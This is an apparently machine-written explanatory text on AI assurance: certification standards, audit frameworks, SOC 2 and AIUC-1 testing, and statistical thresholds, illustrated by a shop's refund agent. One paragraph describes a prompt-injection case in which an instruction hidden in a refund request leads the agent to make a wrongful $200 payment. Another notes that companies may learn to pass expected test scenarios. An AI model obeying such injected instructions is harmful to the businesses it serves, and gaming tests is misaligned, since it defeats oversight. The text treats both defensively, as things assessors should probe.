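| Who follows it | Any organisation that chooses to | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Whose interests it protects | The organisation weighs its own objectives and its effects on others | Health, safety and fundamental rights |
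| Who checks | A certifier, if the organisation wants a certificate | Usually the provider itself before sale, and public authorities afterwards |
| Consequence of failure | Loss of the certificate | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms |

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prove compliance with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. A firm can design its management system around its own objectives and neglect a danger to the public that the Act covers. European standards bodies have therefore drafted a separate standard for the article, prEN 18286, which they put out for public comment in October 2025.

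The legal duty has stronger penalties but usually weaker checks before release. For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own quality management system, and no outsider has to see it first. A company with both an accredited certificate and a legal duty would face a yearly outside audit and a possible fine. Neither arrangement alone provides both.

### Do certified firms get better results?

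ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have a track record, but researchers have studied two older, related standards for decades. The better studies compare each certified firm with an uncertified one of similar size in the same industry and follow both over time. Comparing certified firms with all the others would be misleading, because well-run firms are more likely to seek a certificate.

In 2010, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared firms that adopted ISO 9001 with matched firms that hadn't, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. They also became slightly more likely to report no injuries that qualified for workers' compensation, but the total cost of injuries didn't change. Matching can't remove every difference between firms. For example, a manager might seek a certificate because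 the firm already plans to expand, in which case it would have grown anyway.

In a study published in 2006, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed US factories over 11 years. Factories grew faster after they were certified, but improvements in their operations didn't explain the growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to learn about suppliers. This suggests that the certificate worked partly as a signal to buyers, which won orders whether or not anything inside the factory had changed. An AI company could benefit in the same way without its models becoming any safer.

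Pollution is a closer comparison, because the harm falls on outsiders and can be measured. In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that US plants with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, after adjusting for the kinds of plants that seek certification. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so a standard for routines can apparently change results. However, these plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, which published the figures, whereas no such register records a refund agent's wrongful refusals.

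The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which is more like the White House Accord, had less encouraging results. The industry set it up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, and at first members faced neither outside audits nor penalties. King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing its share of the work. The Accord requires an outside assessor, so it should do better, but only if the assessor can find faults and the company has reason to fear the report.

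Other researchers have studied whether staff at certified firms follow the routines. In 2007, Olivier Boiral described how some of the nine certified organisations he studied in Canada had adopted ISO 14001 largely as a ceremony, with documents that had little connection to daily work. In a 2011 study, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that, among plants with the same certificate, those that carried out the standard well had better environmental results afterwards than those that carried it out poorly. Christmann and Glen Taylor had earlier found that certified firms in China followed ISO 9000 more seriously when their customers monitored them and could punish lapses.

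These studies suggest that ISO/IEC 42001 may improve the results of firms that use it seriously, but that the certificate won't reliably show which firms those are. A firm is probably more likely to follow its own rules if its customers ask for test results and decision records, and would leave if these were poor.

No study of AI certification appears to compare certified firms with similar uncertified ones. Such a study would be feasible for refund agents. Researchers would need about 35,000 ineligible requests in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.8%. Nine shops could supply that many in two months, but with so few shops, a single badly run one could decide the result. The study would therefore need many more shops, with fewer requests from each.

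If the researchers counted the incidents that each firm reported, certified firms might look worse simply because their staff noticed and recorded more of them. Sending the same hidden test requests to every shop's agent would avoid this.

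## How the fields are combined in practice, and where they conflict

By now the refund shop could hold a risk register, test records, an assurance case, an auditor's report and a management system certificate. People from different professions produce these documents, and the board still has to work out what they mean together. Two recent projects try to merge the methods into one assessment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a framework and tried it on two systems, and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, announced a service for AI agents in October 2026.

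### A framework for a whole system

Kim and colleagues designed their framework for outside assessors to use on any AI system, from the first idea to monitoring after release. The assessor starts with a responsibility matrix, a tool from project management that lists six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities) against the stages of the system's life, so the assessor knows whom to ask about what. The questions come from an interview protocol. For instance, the assessor asks leaders what would make them shut the system down, and deployers how they decided the model was ready. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.

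The next part is a maturity matrix, a format that software engineers have used for decades to grade how well an organisation works. This one covers 41 subjects, from the system's purpose to its monitoring. The assessor grades the process and the outcome separately for each subject, on a scale from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading"). If the refund shop had a detailed plan for halting payments but its alerts went to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, it would get a high grade for process and a low one for outcome.

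The last part is a report template modelled on a financial auditor's report, with a scope, an opinion, the basis for the opinion and recommendations. The assessor converts the 82 grades into one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not get enough access to judge.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but the evidence doesn't show best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

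The overall rating is the lowest that any stage receives, and a single "lagging" grade is enough to hold a stage at 2. This stops a company from making up for a missing off switch with excellent paperwork. But all subjects count equally, so a missing record of how the team cleaned its data lowers the rating as much as a missing off switch. The rule also magnifies mistakes. If an assessor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly writing "lagging" in each of the 82 places, a system that deserves a 3 or a 4 has a 56% chance of getting a 2.

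*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, an interview study, raises a more basic objection to maturity ladders. The study used one itself but dropped it after 18 interviews because higher levels were not always better. It now proposes that safeguards should match the authority an organisation gives the AI, though this is a hypothesis that nobody has tested on a larger sample. For example, an agent that only recommends refunds may need no more than basic monitoring, while an agent that pays them needs much more. The framework's 41 separate subjects preserve some of this detail, but it still grades both agents on the same ladder.

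### What the two trials found

Kim and colleagues first tried the framework on a tool that a large private firm had built to label business documents. They interviewed four employees. One, a leader, described pressure from the business "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain", although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. A designer said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

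The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and the agency was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end-users but nobody in need of housing. One end-user wanted to know how the model would affect people downstream but had found no way to get concrete information. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge of early decisions was lost when earlier staff left. The same end-user struggled with the assessors' questions and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them at all.

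In both cases an earlier assessment could have helped, before people left and before the firm paid for a tool that nobody wanted. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that an organisation with little money for assurance spend it at the start, when deciding whether to build the system.

The trials show that the interviews can bring out serious problems, but not that the framework does this better than an ordinary conversation would. Anyone who talked to the staff of an abandoned project would probably learn that nobody had wanted it. The researchers also used the interviews about the labelling tool to design the maturity matrix, then applied the matrix to the same tool, so only the housing trial comes close to an independent test.

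More seriously, the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. They tested the half of the framework that deals with process but barely tested the half that deals with outcomes. Under a strict reading of their own rules, both systems would get a rating of 1 for inadequate access.

They also showed the framework to six experts: three from large financial companies, two lawyers from the car industry and the director of a non-profit. Each gave an opinion after a presentation of about ten minutes. Most thought the framework was sound and covered the right people and stages, and one valued it for promoting "a mutual understanding of what good looks like". Another found it too general. Three wanted changes for companies that build on somebody else's model. The refund shop is one of these companies. It can't show an assessor how its supplier collected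 the training data, so it too could receive a 1 however well it had tested the agent.

One of the lawyers could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to such an assessment. Three of the experts expected errors, partly because assessors would judge the same facts differently. The researchers could have checked this by having two assessors grade the same system separately. That would have been more informative than the opinions of six people recruited through the researchers' own contacts and referrals.

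Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They would want a randomised study over several years to test whether the framework improves AI systems. They also disclose funding from NIST and from a university centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC. PwC has a commercial interest in the subject because, according to CPA Canada, it already offers assurance on AI.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 in one package

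A commercial service from AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines SOC 2 examinations, which many companies already buy, with quarterly tests of AI agents. The tests use AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call the service the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

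The service fills a gap in SOC 2, whose criteria date from 2017, before companies sold agents built on large language models. An agent can cause a loss even when every ordinary control works. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in a refund request, telling a shop's agent to treat a worn coat as unworn, and the agent pays out $200. The agent was allowed to read messages and make payments, two engineers had approved its last update, and the logs are complete, so a SOC 2 auditor might find nothing wrong with these controls. An assessor who tests the agent would send it such messages and see whether it pays.

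AICPA is also revising SOC 2, and its draft criteria are open for comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG expects the revision to cover emerging technologies such as AI. This may narrow the gap, but an examination of controls would still not measure how often an agent makes mistakes.

AIUC-1 testing may not measure this either. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an unsigned online guide, reports that the certification of UiPath, an automation company, covered "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios". Testers choose scenarios because they look dangerous, so the results can reveal weaknesses without giving a failure rate. If the agent had instead been given 2,000 random requests from real use and handled them all correctly, its failure rate would be below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Companies may also learn to pass the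 scenarios they expect, though AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which should make that harder.

Sellers of assurance stand to gain from the gap. AICPA sets the SOC 2 criteria and represents the accountants who sell the examinations. According to the assurance firm Schellman, AIUC's business is certifying, auditing and insuring AI agents. AIUC publishes the AIUC-1 standard and accredits the firms that assess companies against it, whereas different organisations do these jobs for ISO/IEC 42001. In November, the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced that it had become an accredited AIUC-1 assessor, so it also gains from demand for the standard.

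Insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because a lenient certificate could lead to expensive claims. This applies only to losses its policies cover. The shop has nothing to claim for when its agent wrongly refuses a refund, so an insurer would have little financial reason to look for that problem. The joint service is only weeks old, and there are no independent results on whether certified agents fail less often than others.

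### Four abstraction errors

A SOC 2 auditor examines the service that a company describes, an AIUC-1 assessor examines agents, and the Carnegie Mellon framework covers one AI system. The SOC 2 auditor can miss anything the company leaves out of its description. AICPA has published a separate draft on how companies should describe their systems, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*.

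Brundage and colleagues identify four kinds of abstraction error, in which a sound finding about one part misleads people about the whole. One of these, portfolio blindness, comes from auditing the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier AI company may have strong safeguards on its public model while its own researchers use a less restricted version with access to more tools. In the shop's case, an auditor could approve the refund agent on the main website without learning that an older version still answers the outlet store's customers.

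Configuration drift occurs when the setup in use no longer matches the one that was audited, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose the shop raises the payment limit from $200 to $500. The agent's error rate stays at 1%, or 20 wrong payments a month, but the most those payments could cost rises from $4,000 to $10,000. The test result is still accurate, but it no longer supports the conclusion that losses will stay within the board's $5,000 limit.

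Components that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. Suppose the shop has another agent that sends replacements for goods that arrive broken. A customer reports a broken lamp to both agents, and one sends a new lamp while the other refunds the old one. Each agent has followed its own policy correctly, so testing either one alone would find no fault. Testing a model alone can also overstate the danger, because good controls around it may make the whole system safe.

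The fourth kind is a mismatch between security boundaries. An AI company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the servers that store its models more exposed. A thief who copied a model could run it without those safeguards. The shop could make a similar mistake by securing its chat page but keeping the agent's instructions in a shared folder that every contractor can edit.

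Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the company as the main unit and examine its models, systems, computing hardware and governance together. Two of the paper's listed authors work at AIUC, which would benefit from more auditing, but readers can easily recognise the four errors without trusting anybody's motives. A company-wide audit has the opposite weakness, because a favourable conclusion about how a large retailer governs its AI could hide one badly built refund agent. A buyer of that agent would still need it tested.

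### Few audits of how the parts fit together

Aviation has long checked how parts work together. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) begins with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. According to the paper, Boeing had changed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to deal with the software's errors. Aviation audits of interactions between parts normally have an independent auditor, a recognised standard, and tests at the level where the fault would appear.

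To see whether audits of AI meet these conditions, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that examined a model's connections with other components, systems or people. Of these 58, 65.5% only proposed or described a method. Most of the audits lacked an independent outside auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. The documents named 33 qualities to assess, but the three specific to integration (compatibility, completeness and oversight) each appeared in about 10% or fewer. Some papers presented as system audits reported only the accuracy of the model.

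One reason is access, because the parts often belong to different companies. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving outside vendors, yet some failures start where one company depends on another. Davis and colleagues mention Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. No test of the model's answers could have predicted this. The refund shop faces the same risk with its supplier. It could cut off the model during a practice run and check that requests go to clerks.

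The review covers published research better than commercial practice. Its searches date from November 2024, before most companies used agents, and covered mainly academic databases. Researchers have good reason to publish proposals, but commercial auditors usually keep their clients' reports confidential. Some of the audits the review didn't find may therefore exist, but other assessors can't learn from them.

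### "Validated" and "low risk"

Even when assessors look at the same system, they may misunderstand one another. A supplier could truthfully describe the refund agent as "validated" in any of these situations:

| Field | What "validation" means | What might have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Software testing | Checking that the system meets its users' needs | Customers with broken parcels tried to claim a refund, and most succeeded |
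| Machine learning | Measuring a model during development in order to adjust it | The team compared ten sets of instructions and kept the best |
| Bank supervision | Critical review of a model's design, results and continued performance | An outside reviewer challenged the team's assumptions |
| The Carnegie Mellon framework | The stage at which a team decides that a model is good enough to deploy | The team looked at its test results and approved the agent |

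Kim and colleagues also call their own trials of the framework "validation". A buyer who sees the word in a report should ask who did what, and on which requests.

The word "risk" causes similar confusion. In machine learning theory, a model's risk is its average loss on new cases. If a wrong payment counts as a loss of 1 and a correct refusal as 0, the refund agent's estimated risk is 0.6%. An auditor might write that the risk is 5%, meaning the chance of missing a material error in the team's statement. The shop's risk manager might use "risk" for the expected loss with the circuit breaker in place, which is $3,600 a month. All three figures can be correct, but a board member who saw only the first two might think the auditor had found the agent eight times worse than the team had claimed.

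A shared glossary helps, but it won't resolve disagreements about whose losses count. A bank supervisor might not record a wrongly refused refund as a risk, whereas a safety engineer would.

### Yearly audits and weekly changes

Financial auditors usually report once a year, on a period that has ended. An AI team may change its agent every week. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of pushing the refund agent's error rate to 4%, which costs the shop $12,000 a month. The chance of this happening at least once is 23% in the 13 weeks between quarterly tests and 65% in a year. On average, a quarterly test would find the fault after about six weeks and $18,000 in losses, and a yearly test would find it after about six months and $72,000 in losses.

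Brundage and colleagues would time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and other slow-changing matters periodically and in depth. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor settings and behaviour. However, the most frequent checks are the hardest for an outsider to carry out. The refund team can test its own agent every Monday, but few shops will pay an independent assessor to do so. As a practical compromise, the team can run the weekly tests, and the assessor can visit each quarter to confirm that no week is missing and repeat a few tests chosen at random.

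### Pass or fail against a measured rate

The weekly test also needs a rule for when to stop the agent, but auditors usually report a verdict, while evaluators usually report a rate. Of the audits Davis and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% produced numerical measures and 34.5% produced categorical results such as pass or fail. Some produced both.

A pass or fail result doesn't show how far an agent is from the limit. With a limit of 1%, an agent whose true error rate is 0.98% passes and one at 1.02% fails, although they differ by less than one wrong payment a month. An agent at 0.1% gets the same pass as the one at 0.98%, which makes almost ten times as many mistakes. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* cites earlier research on why the yes-or-no terms of traditional safety engineering don't suit systems whose outputs depend partly on chance. In its interviews, statistical evidence was one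 of four ways organisations established trust. The others were operational, engineering-based and containment-based, such as a payment limit that the agent can't change.

But the board has to make a yes-or-no decision, and it needs more than an error rate to do so. It can use the rate in a pass-or-fail test if somebody uses statistics to choose the threshold. Suppose the team tests 300 fresh ineligible requests every week. Stopping the agent after any wrong payment would be too strict, since even a good agent seldom gets through 300 requests without one. If the team stops it after six or more wrong payments in a week, an agent with an acceptable error rate of 0.6% will fail in only about 1% of weeks, while an agent whose rate has jumped to 4% will fail in 98% of them. Labelling the requests would take a clerk about ten hours and cost $250. The team should report the number of wrong payments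 along with the pass or fail, because a rise from one to five over several weeks is a warning even if the agent passes every time.

### Building a profession

An assessor needs some statistics to set such a rule, and needs to know how the shop works to notice that two agents might compensate the same customer. Kim and colleagues add the skill of explaining technical questions to people such as the housing agency's staff. Few people have all of these skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. Buyers still need some way to judge whether an assessor is competent.

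In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) considered three routes:

| Route | What somebody would check | What the shop would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Certify professionals | A person's knowledge, skills and conduct | The assessor has shown competence and accepted a code of ethics |
| Certify processes | A method of assurance, such as a procedure for bias audits | The assessor's method meets a standard |
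| Accredit firms | A firm's competence and impartiality | The firm can do this kind of work reliably |

DSIT chose to start with professionals. The other two routes, certifying assurance procedures and accrediting assurance firms, depend more heavily on agreed standards for assurance work, and many of the standards for AI were still in development. A body that certified a bias audit procedure in 2025 would have had little to compare it with. People can learn to question a sample, recognise a conflict of interest and report the limits of their work honestly before anyone has agreed on the best way to test an AI agent. Accreditation was already possible where a standard existed, as it did for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001.

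In the United States, AIUC published its own standard and began accrediting firms to assess against it, without waiting for national bodies to agree. This gave buyers a usable standard sooner than the British route would have, but fewer organisations have a say, because one company decides both what the standard contains and who may apply it.

Certifying assessors doesn't guarantee good assessments. The Arthur Andersen partners who approved Enron's accounts were licensed, but their firm still had an interest in keeping Enron as a client. A certified assessor can also carefully apply a poor method. Certification would be more useful if the certifying body could investigate complaints and remove people from its register, since assessors would then risk losing their certification by approving a bad system.

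By September 2026, DSIT's consortium had only begun work on a code of ethics and a skills framework. Until these exist, the refund shop will have to judge assessors for itself. It could show each candidate the team's report of 300 clean tests and check whether they ask how many times the team had tried before.
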